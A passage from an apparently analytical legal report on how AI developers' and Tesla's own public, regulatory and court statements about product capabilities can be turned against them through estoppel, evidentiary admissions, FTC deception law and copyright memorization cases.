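Another difficulty is that some of OpenAI's arguments were about law rather than fact. It is a fact that GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes, but whether its output was defamatory, given the warnings, depends on how the law applies to the facts. Federal courts disagree about whether judicial estoppel covers legal positions. According to Willett, the appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland limits the doctrine to factual positions, while the one that covers California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has applied it to legal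 ones. He thinks extending it to legal positions is dangerous because law develops, and a rule that freezes a litigant's legal position can "freeze the law with it".

The disagreement could matter more for other AI cases. A company might win one suit by arguing that a chatbot's output is the company's own protected speech, then argue in another that the company is not the speaker. Because both are legal positions, a California court might stop the company from taking the second one, while a Virginia court would probably allow it.

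If the customers did persuade a judge, OpenAI could no longer assert that ChatGPT is reliable, but the customers would still have to prove that the advertisements misled them and cost them money. They would do better to use OpenAI's brief as evidence against the company, because that requires none of the three factors.

### Regulatory estoppel and the pollution exclusion

Regulatory estoppel stops a company from contradicting in court what it said to win a regulator's approval. American courts developed it in disputes about who should pay for industrial pollution.

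Before 1970, a standard business liability policy covered damage from an "occurrence", which insurers defined as an accident that caused damage the policyholder neither expected nor intended. The definition included continuous or repeated exposure to harmful conditions, so a slow leak from a tank could qualify. In 1970, the industry's rating organizations, which filed standard policy wording for many insurers, asked state regulators to approve a clause that excluded pollution unless its release was "sudden and accidental". They presented the clause as a clarification. Pennsylvania's insurance department was assured in a memorandum that coverage would not decrease, according to the policyholders' lawyers quoted in Insurance Journal's *Penn. Court Rules Long-term Pollution Case Against Insurers Should Proceed* (2001).

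When the cleanup bills arrived, insurers argued that "sudden" meant abrupt. On that reading, the clause removed coverage for nearly all industrial pollution, since most of it seeps out over years. Policyholders answered that "sudden" could also mean unexpected, and that the insurance industry had told regulators so.

In *Morton Intern. v. General Acc. Ins.* (1993), the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed with the insurers that "sudden" meant abrupt, but refused to let them rely on that meaning. The industry had described a drastic cut in coverage to regulators as a clarification, and had won approval without offering to lower its prices. The court therefore held insurers to the impression their representatives had given, and allowed the clause to exclude only pollution that a policyholder had released intentionally. Morton still gained nothing, because the court found that the companies whose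 liabilities it had inherited had expected or intended the damage.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court went further. In *Sunbeam Corp. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance* (2000), it agreed to consider whether insurers may enforce an exclusion "in a manner different than was represented to gain approval", and in *Sunbeam Corporation v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (2001), it held that they may not. Its version of the rule resembles judicial estoppel, except that the earlier statement was made to an agency instead of a court. A policyholder has to show what the industry told the state insurance department and that the insurer now takes the opposite position. The policyholder doesn't have to show that the department relied on the statement, which would be very hard to prove decades after the officials had retired.

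The ruling did not award Sunbeam any money. According to FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Issues Two Important Insurance Coverage Opinions*, the case went back to the lower court so that Sunbeam could try to prove what had happened, including whether the insurers had misled the department.

*Sunbeam* also bound individual insurers to statements their industry had made collectively, as Houston Harbaugh's *Judge Wettick Explores the Scope of Regulatory Estoppel* stresses. AI developers have trade associations too, and if one of them assured a regulator that its members' models could not do something, a court following *Sunbeam* might hold each member to that assurance, even a member whose staff never saw it.

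West Virginia's highest court had reached a similar result in 1992, but most courts that have considered regulatory estoppel have rejected it. Many hold that a judge must apply clear contract language as written, without considering what either side said about it beforehand. Another common objection is that ordinary estoppel requires reliance, and the policyholder never saw the memorandum and so did not rely on it. Some judges doubt that anyone misled the regulators. A federal judge in Georgia thought the industry's statements less devious than they first looked, because the old policies had never covered damage that a policyholder expected or intended.

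The contract objection is strong in insurance, where both sides need to know what a policy means without searching a regulator's archives. It is weaker when the dispute is about what a product can do, since there may be no contract wording to protect. The reliance objection does not really address the reason for the rule. Policyholders could not negotiate the standard clause, so the regulator's review was their main protection, and an insurer that misinformed the regulator removed that protection.

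Policyholders' lawyers say that the industry later did the same thing again. Beveridge & Diamond's *Beware of "Absolutes"* (2018) says that insurers told regulators in the mid-1980s that a new "absolute" exclusion, though "overdrafted", reached only industrial pollution, and then used it to refuse product liability claims. The firm's account is partisan, but if it is right, the industry's first experience did not deter it much, although *Morton* and *Sunbeam* had not yet been decided in the mid-1980s.

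### A developer that tells a regulator its model lacks an ability

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells federal safety officials that its new model cannot find unknown flaws in software, and the officials raise no objection to its release. A year later, a rival steals the model. The developer sues in a Pennsylvania court for very large damages, arguing that the model can find unknown flaws and is worth a great deal to security companies. The rival invokes regulatory estoppel.

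The rival has a respectable argument under *Sunbeam*. The developer made a statement to an agency, got the release it wanted, and has now taken the opposite position in court. The argument wouldn't depend on whether the officials believed the statement.

The developer could respond that the two statements covered different things, perhaps because it had described the model with its safeguards on, while the thief took the model without them. It could also say that it tested in good faith and discovered the ability only after release. Pennsylvania's courts have not had to decide whether an honest mistake of that kind excuses a company, but they would probably consider the argument.

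A more basic problem is that *Morton* and *Sunbeam* depend on a regulator having the power to approve or refuse. Insurers needed permission to use the clause, whereas American developers share their models with the government voluntarily. A court might treat a decision such as lifting export controls on Anthropic's models as an approval, but that would extend a minority rule from insurance to a very different setting.

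The rival would also have to find out what the developer had said. Insurers filed their memorandum with state insurance departments, where lawyers eventually found it, but much of what an AI developer tells the government about its systems' hacking ability may be confidential or classified.

Even if the rival overcame all this, the result would be odd. The court would decide the case on the false assumption that the model can't find unknown flaws, and a thief would win. In *Keathley*, Justice Sotomayor similarly complained that judicial estoppel was most likely to benefit the person accused of causing the accident, whom the bankrupt man's silence had not harmed. Defenders of estoppel can answer that the threat of losing a valuable claim would make developers more careful in front of regulators. That may be true of a developer that expects to sue over the ability one day, but the threat would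 do little to deter one that simply wants the launch to go ahead.

The ruling might alert the officials who received the false statement that they had been misinformed, but it would give them nothing else. Estoppel does not require the developer to correct what it told them. Patent law imposes something like that duty in one setting, by expecting applicants to reconcile what they tell the patent office with what they tell other agencies.

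### Who can use each doctrine

| Doctrine | Who can invoke it | What it achieves | Which misstatement it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial estoppel | Usually any opponent in a later case, even a stranger to the first one | It bars the later position and can end a whole claim | Either. Where disclaimers won the first case, it would catch later overstatement. |
| Equitable estoppel | Only a person who relied on the developer's statement | It stops the developer from going back on what it told that person | Mostly overstatement to customers |
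| Regulatory estoppel | An opponent in court, in the few states that accept it, and so far in insurance disputes | It holds the company to what it told the regulator | Mostly understatement to a regulator, if the company later claims the ability in court |

Each of these doctrines stops a party from making a particular argument in a lawsuit. None gives anyone a right to compensation by itself, so the lawsuit must have another legal basis, such as a contract, an injury or a false advertisement.

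Estoppel also works only against a developer that changes its position. Suppose the developer in the Pennsylvania example had never sued its rival and had kept telling regulators, customers and courts that its model could not find unknown flaws. No form of estoppel would have applied, even though the developer would have understated a dangerous capability to everyone.

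## Using a developer's own statements as evidence against it

If estoppel fails, an opponent can still show the developer's earlier statement to the judge or jury and let them draw their own conclusions. This is much easier because none of estoppel's requirements apply, and it works whether the developer overstated or understated what its system can do.

American courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, since a party doesn't need to cross-examine itself. A developer therefore can't use the exemption to introduce its own reassuring blog posts, but if an opponent quotes part of a statement unfairly, Rule 106 lets the developer show the jury the rest.

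### Whose words count as the company's

The rule covers statements by anyone the company authorized to speak on the subject, including system cards, launch announcements and a chief executive's remarks to investors. It also covers statements by employees who weren't authorized to speak, if they made them while employed and about a matter within their job. An engineer's internal message about the model she is testing qualifies. Her message about the company's finances probably doesn't, and anything she tells a reporter after resigning doesn't either, although she could still testify about what she saw.

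A company can also adopt an outsider's statement as its own. A developer has probably done so if its system card presents an outside tester's findings as a correct account of its model, but may not have if it only links to them. A trade association's assurance would count as the developer's statement only if the developer had authorized or endorsed it. This requirement is stricter than the Pennsylvania rule that held each insurer to what its industry had told regulators.

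### Explaining a statement away

Most of a developer's statements about its systems are evidentiary admissions. The jury decides how much weight to give them, and the developer may explain that an engineer was guessing or that the model has changed since. A judicial admission is a formal concession made in the lawsuit, such as a fact the developer admits in its answer to the complaint. It settles the point, so the developer can't offer evidence against it unless the judge lets the developer withdraw it.

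Judicial admissions bind a party only in the case where it makes them. In later cases, a party's assertions in its earlier court papers are generally ordinary evidence, which the party can explain. Federal courts make an exception for inconsistent pleadings, so a defense that a developer pleaded only in the alternative would probably be inadmissible.

Companies can also use their opponents' own statements as evidence. In a June 2025 pretrial order in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to bar Tesla from using the plaintiffs' earlier complaints as evidence against them, including one from their separate suit against the driver who had hit them.

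### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered within the lane and controlled the speed, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car to 62 miles per hour. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes.

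Tesla gave drivers two very different impressions of Autopilot. The owner's manual limited Autopilot's steering feature to highways with a fully attentive driver, and warned "Never depend on Autosteer to determine an appropriate driving path". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also quotes a Tesla commercial in which the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car's radar would detect any large or dense object in its path and start braking, even if the object were "an alien spaceship". He thought this probably worked better with Autopilot on.

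Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla partly for negligent misrepresentation. Bloom dismissed that claim before trial because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither had relied on anything Tesla said. But she let them use the same statements to support two other claims, that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. Both claims depended partly on what an ordinary buyer would expect the car to do, and a company's advertising is good evidence of that.

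McGee did not think Musk's remarks had affected his decision to buy the car, and there was no evidence that he had seen the commercial. Bloom held that Tesla's promotional videos were relevant whether or not McGee had watched them. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that watching the road was his job, but that he also believed the car would stop for a parked car.

The plaintiffs did not need the hearsay exemption in Rule 801(d)(2) for this purpose, since they were not asking the jury to believe Musk. Bloom ruled on whether the statements were relevant and whether they were unfairly prejudicial. An opponent needs the exemption when it wants the jury to take a statement as true, for example when a developer denies in court an ability that its own system card reports.

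Tesla objected that some of the material described future cars. One video came with a blog post that may have said so, but Bloom reasoned that people could have watched the video without reading the post. She left Tesla free to object at trial to any statement that was clearly a prediction. She also let Tesla tell the jury that engineers classify Autopilot as "Level 2", meaning the driver must supervise it, although the plaintiffs complained that Tesla never used that term with the public. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the court also criticized the plaintiffs for taking some statements out of context, calling this "misleading" and "manipulative".

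The public statements also helped the plaintiffs ask for punitive damages, which in Florida require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had urged carmakers to restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not reply, and Autopilot still worked on roads like the one where McGee crashed. Bloom found that a reasonable jury could conclude from these facts and Tesla's arguably misleading statements that the company had recklessly disregarded human life. A Florida appeals court had recently refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case because it found no evidence that Tesla knew its system was likely to kill or badly injure someone.

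In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The first two sums are Tesla's one-third share of the losses. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told jurors in closing that even the name Autopilot showed a willingness to mislead. The jurors also heard evidence about the car's design and driver monitoring, and jurors give no reasons for their verdicts, so it is impossible to tell how much the marketing contributed.

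Tesla (2025) asked for judgment in its favor or a new trial, arguing among other things that Bloom should not have admitted Musk's statements. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal is pending before the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On July 9, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of those three states also backed Tesla that day, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share of those damages.

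### What a statement can help to prove

Like estoppel, an admission is useful only alongside a valid legal claim. Tesla's misleading statements did not give the crash victims a claim, but they were evidence in the victims' case about the product's design and the company's state of mind. California had to use its advertising rules to pursue Tesla over similar marketing.

An AI developer's own statements could help a plaintiff prove a case against it. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. A system card reporting that the model can carry out such attacks would help show that the harm was foreseeable. If the developer had told customers that its safeguards reliably blocked attacks, an engineer's earlier message describing an easy way around them would help show that the claim was false. If the executive who made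 the claim had read the message, it would also help show that he knew the claim was false. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the damage.

This could discourage safety testing, because a developer that tests thoroughly and writes down what it finds creates evidence against itself, while one that never tests has less to hand over. A developer that didn't test could still be held liable, since the hospital could argue that a reasonable company would have tested.

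### Do models keep copies of what they read?

Developers' statements about how their models work have become evidence in copyright cases. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* counts roughly 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, several of which involve memorization. It quotes A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who say that a model has memorized a text when someone can reconstruct from the model a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that text.

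In comments to the US Copyright Office in 2023, OpenAI wrote that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google wrote that no copy of the training data is present in the model. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over articles that its models reproduced, OpenAI called such output a rare bug and told the court that the newspaper needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples.

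In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite answers on whether an AI model stores the works it was trained on. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models hold no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for the output. The court inferred that the models contained the lyrics from the fact that ChatGPT could reproduce them, and it held that both the storage and the output infringed copyright.

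In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main copyright claims about training and output. The judge still had to decide whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" under British law, and held that it was not, because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different models and different laws. In Munich, the model had reproduced the lyrics nearly word for word. The London evidence depended more on who wrote the prompts. Getty had obtained images bearing its trademark by imitating the exact wording and structure of its own captions, according to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026).

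Experiments on books have since made the broad denials hard to defend. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues studied models that anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, roughly 40 words, and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing so for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. It had memorized far less of most other books.

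Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial products in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They gave each model the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% before it refused to continue.

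A third experiment, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used no text from the target books in its prompts. The researchers gave three models extra training to turn plot summaries into full prose, then asked for books that had not been part of that training. According to Authors Alliance, models trained on an author's other books reproduced up to 60% of a book. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words.

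### How much of the contradiction remains

Developers can answer that none of this resembles ordinary use. A person who asks for help with an email will almost never receive a chapter of Harry Potter, and the experiments do not measure how often that happens. They show what someone can extract with effort, so they do little to refute the claim that reproduction is rare.

The word "learning" is also defensible as shorthand. A model in training adjusts its internal numbers to predict text better, and Haviv and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that models cannot learn some tasks without some memorization. A model can therefore both learn general patterns and memorize particular books.

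The statement that models contain no copies is harder to defend. Haviv and colleagues object that extraction does not prove a copy exists in the legal sense. They compare a model to an encrypted file that nobody has the key to, which arguably isn't a copy even though it contains all the information. They also point out that researchers often supply part of the text, as when Cooper's team prompted models with passages from *The Great Gatsby*.

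That objection has force against short extracts, but a prompt of a few dozen words cannot account for 95.8% of a novel. Nearly all of that text must have come from the model, and the researchers plainly had a way to extract it. OpenAI and Google could still say they meant only that a model holds no readable files, but an official deciding copyright policy would probably have taken them to mean that nobody could get the books back out. The statements are therefore misleading at best about the most heavily memorized books, although whether such a model is legally a "copy" remains open.

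The statements date from 2023, before these experiments, when nobody yet knew that a model could retain most of a novel. But an honest mistake seems less likely because Google and OpenAI both had reason to know that models could retain exact text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2021 paper that researchers from both companies helped write, recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages from OpenAI's GPT-2.

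In one American case, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics have already quoted a statement in an internal company report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". If employees wrote the report as part of their work, it clearly falls under Rule 801(d)(2), and Anthropic would have difficulty saying that memorization was a surprise. The report would not win the case for the publishers, because Anthropic could still argue fair use, the American defense that permits some unlicensed copying. Authors Alliance contends that a reproduced passage does not compete with the book it came from. That argument is weaker for song lyrics, because a few dozen lines can be the whole work.

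## Advertising and consumer protection law

Estoppel and admissions help only someone who already has a legal claim. Advertising law can supply one, because it makes it unlawful in itself to mislead buyers. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can enforce it, so a disappointed customer has to sue under other laws, usually state laws.

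### How a deception case works

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement to Congress. Under the test, a company must have made a claim, omitted information or done something else that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled or that the company intended to mislead. The lack of reliance that defeated the misrepresentation claim in the Florida crash case would therefore not have stopped the FTC.

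The agency judges an advertisement by its overall impression, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so a company can break the law even if every statement in the advertisement is true. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Suppose a developer advertises that its assistant passed the bar exam. That may be true, but a shopkeeper could reasonably take it to mean that the assistant can handle a lease dispute.

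The FTC does not protect people from every misreading. It once observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry is made in Denmark, but that this does not make it deceptive to sell "Danish pastry" made elsewhere. It also considers the audience, so it judges a claim aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A benchmark score that would mislead television viewers might be clear to software engineers.

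Materiality is usually easy to establish because the FTC presumes it for any express claim and for information about a product's safety, cost, purpose or effectiveness. The puffery defense is limited. When one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC refused to treat the phrase as harmless because the rest of the advertisement was also grossly exaggerated.

Advertisers also need evidence for their factual claims, known as substantiation. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains in *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. A company that guesses breaks this rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

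The substantiation requirement is especially useful against AI companies because the FTC can ask what tests the developer had when it advertised an ability, which avoids arguments about how well testers elicited the ability. If the developer had no tests, the FTC can win without finding out what the model can do.

### When a disclaimer fails

Under the 1983 policy, accurate text further down a page may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers may not be enough either. A company that first attracts a buyer with a deceptive advertisement may break the law even if it tells the buyer the truth before the sale.

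A warning in the terms of use is weak on all these counts. Most customers see it after the advertisement has persuaded them, if they read it at all. Microsoft's "for entertainment purposes only" warning would have been a poor defense of its Copilot advertisements because it contradicted their message instead of qualifying it.

A disclaimer is more likely to protect the developer if it is clear, sits next to the claim and limits it, as in "98% accurate on academic essays". It may also protect the developer when the buyer is sophisticated, such as a hospital whose lawyers negotiated the contract.

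OpenAI's disclaimers helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation suit in Georgia, but that case was about whether one experienced user took one answer as fact. An advertising case would be about what OpenAI promised to people who might never have used ChatGPT. The warning under ChatGPT's text box would help less in such a case, because people see it only after opening the product.

### What the FTC has pursued

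According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the FTC had brought 13 cases by August 2026 over AI washing, which means overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check the chatbot's work. DoNotPay also claimed that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website using only an email address, according to the FTC's letters to people who commented on the case.

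DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer without evidence. DoNotPay's failure to test the service was enough for the FTC's main charge, so the agency did not have to measure how good the service was.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as more than 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the underlying model had been built to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. In tests, the tool was right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, on AI-generated text that was not academic.

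Workado may well have had a good score on academic text. If so, its mistake was to apply that score too broadly, as a developer does when it quotes a benchmark result without the conditions that produced it. The order did not require Workado to pay anything, but the company must email its customers about the settlement, keep the evidence for any future claim about effectiveness, and post a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim.

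A third case involved Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-powered security scanners that it said could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design an outside tester's report and removed negative findings from it without telling customers. The settlement let some customers cancel their contracts. A developer that edited an outside tester's findings before quoting them to buyers would run a similar risk.

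These remedies are modest partly because the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* limited the agency's power to recover money directly through the courts. The FTC now relies more on its own administrative proceedings and on state attorneys general. Its larger judgments have mostly been against sellers of business opportunities, and none of the companies on Loeb & Loeb's list of FTC cases develops frontier models.

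### Rytr and the FTC's position in 2026

The FTC also pursued Rytr, which it did not accuse of misdescribing its product. Rytr sold a writing tool that could draft customer reviews, among other things. The agency alleged that the review feature gave users the means to deceive people, and in December 2024 it banned Rytr from offering any AI service for generating reviews.

A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the ban aside. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had itself written deceptive marketing or knew that customers were using its reviews to break the law, and it acknowledged that the tool had honest uses. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman,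 had argued in dissent that the complaint's theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils or paper.

In *The AI Enforcement Paradox* (2026), the lawyer Meetesh Patel described the reversal as part of a federal retreat. The retreat covers liability for what customers do with a tool, but not capability claims. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cited DoNotPay as an example. In March 2026 it settled with Air AI, which had claimed its product could replace human customer-service staff. The settlement included an $18 million judgment and banned the company's operators from marketing business opportunities.

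On July 1, 2026, the FTC published a *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect without telling them, even to comply with a state law. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that a model's unintended errors would not violate section 5, but a company could violate it by understating how often those errors occur.

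The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, doubted in its comments that the FTC could bring many cases on this basis. It examined what the major AI companies tell their users and concluded that the companies may not have made any material promises that they could have broken. If so, a company's modest wording protects it as long as its advertising is equally modest.

### Tesla's two accounts of "Full Self-Driving"

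Tesla's dealings with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) are the clearest example of a company describing one capability in two ways. The DMV licenses carmakers and dealers, and a company needs its permit to put autonomous vehicles on public roads. In late 2019, the DMV began to press Tesla about the software it sold as "Full Self-Driving". Tesla had no permit to deploy autonomous vehicles, so it had a strong reason to tell the DMV that the software did not make a car autonomous.

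Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported on letters Tesla sent to the DMV, which the transparency website PlainSite had obtained. In November 2020, Tesla told the DMV that the test version of Full Self-Driving was "not capable of recognizing or responding to" emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris or bad weather, among other things. In December, it wrote that the software would remain at Level 2, where a driver must supervise the car, even after its full release. Tesla was then charging customers $10,000 extra for the feature, and Musk was telling investors that it would turn customers' cars into robotaxis that earned money.

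On March 9, 2021, California DMV officials asked Tesla about Elon Musk's prediction that its cars would reach Level 5, the ability to drive themselves anywhere, by the end of the year. CJ Moore of Tesla answered that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality", according to notes the DMV released (California DMV, 2021). To move to higher levels of automation, the software would have to drive on the order of one or two million miles between driver interventions.

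Two months later, Tesla's website was advertising a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The two descriptions come very close to a real contradiction, since they concerned the same product at about the same time. Tesla's best answer was that the website described what the software would do one day.

In November 2023, the DMV filed accusations of false advertising against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving for years and that the First Amendment protected its use of them (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). The first argument resembles estoppel, since Tesla was claiming that the DMV had tolerated the names for too long to object.

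An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes her finding that the name Full Self-Driving was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She rejected Tesla's argument that no reasonable person would take the name literally. She also rejected the claim that the website described the future, because Tesla had written it in the present tense. She concluded that Tesla had used the ambiguity of "Autopilot" to mislead people, though she did not find that name flatly false.

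The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so the factory could stay open, and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer license suspended for a month. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

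On February 17, 2026, the California DMV reported that it would not suspend Tesla because the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). That month, Tesla also asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV decision that it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026).

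The DMV got Tesla to change its advertising, but only about five years after the company had told the agency how limited the software was. Customers received no money because the case did not establish a loss that the judge could measure. The threat to Tesla's licenses probably made the company act, and an AI developer has no comparable sales license to lose.

Tesla broke the law because the account it gave buyers was misleading, not because it gave the DMV a different one. Its statements to the DMV were largely accurate and were useful mainly as evidence that Tesla knew what the software could not do.

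### Lawsuits by customers and competitors

Customers can sue under state consumer protection statutes, often as a class, which lets one case cover thousands of people with small losses. Tesla's customers tried this over a statement on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025, a federal judge in California allowed them to sue together. The judge thought most buyers had probably seen the statement, because Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising and relies heavily on its own website (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

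On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court reversed the judge's decision to let Tesla customers sue as a class, because they could not show that every member of the class had seen the company's statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that the court did not decide whether the statement was false. Each customer can still sue alone, but few will find it worthwhile to sue over the price of one software option, a difficulty the FTC and the DMV don't face.

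Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, that was not ready when the phone went on sale. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the resulting class action, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covers about 37 million devices, and buyers who qualify could receive between $25 and $95 per device.

According to Loeb & Loeb, the customers used a survey to estimate the value of the missing feature. It suggested that the Siri advertising had raised what people would pay for a phone by 5.5%. At an average price of about $1,110, that came to roughly $61 a phone, or $2.26 billion in all. Apple settled for about 11% of that total.

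Apple had reasonable defenses. It had disclosed that the features would arrive gradually, and people buy iPhones for many reasons other than Siri. It also argued that customers suffer no loss once the promised feature arrives. No court ruled on these points, so the settlement sets no precedent, though it shows what an overstated capability can cost a company.

A year earlier, the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, had reviewed the same campaign. It objected to an "Available Now" banner above features that were not yet available, and found that Apple's footnotes did not correct the banner's message. Apple withdrew a video demonstration. Companies can ignore the NAD's recommendations, but the customers' lawyers quoted its findings in their complaint, which gives companies more reason to take the NAD seriously.

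Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. A competitor must show that a statement of fact in commercial advertising was false or misleading, was material, deceived or tended to deceive a substantial part of its audience, and hurt or is likely to hurt the competitor's business. If the statement is literally false, the court can presume that it deceived people. Otherwise, the competitor usually needs a survey to prove deception. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out that a competitor can ask the court to stop the campaign before trial, which may matter more than damages.

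Anthropic could in theory have sued OpenAI under the Lanham Act over its September 2026 launch post, which compared the two companies' ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. Because OpenAI had disclosed its own harness in a footnote, Anthropic would probably have needed a survey showing that the comparison misled buyers. Anthropic might also have hesitated to invite the same scrutiny of its own launch posts.

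### Why understated danger is harder to reach

In all these examples, a company made a product sound better than it was. Buyers notice when a product disappoints them, competitors notice lost sales, and both have a reason to complain. Nobody has a similar reason to complain when a developer understates a model's usefulness.

Advertising law can still apply to a safety claim if the company made the claim to buyers and it mattered to them. NGL Labs ran an anonymous messaging app marketed to children, and the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed its automated moderation filtered out harmful content. According to Loeb & Loeb, NGL agreed in 2024 to pay $4.5 million to the FTC and $500,000 to Los Angeles County. The claim mattered to customers because it described a safeguard meant to protect their own children.

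A developer could run the same legal risk by telling schools that its model cannot explain how to make a weapon. The FTC would presume that an express claim like that is material. The developer would also need to substantiate the claim by showing that competent testers had tried hard to get the model to do so.

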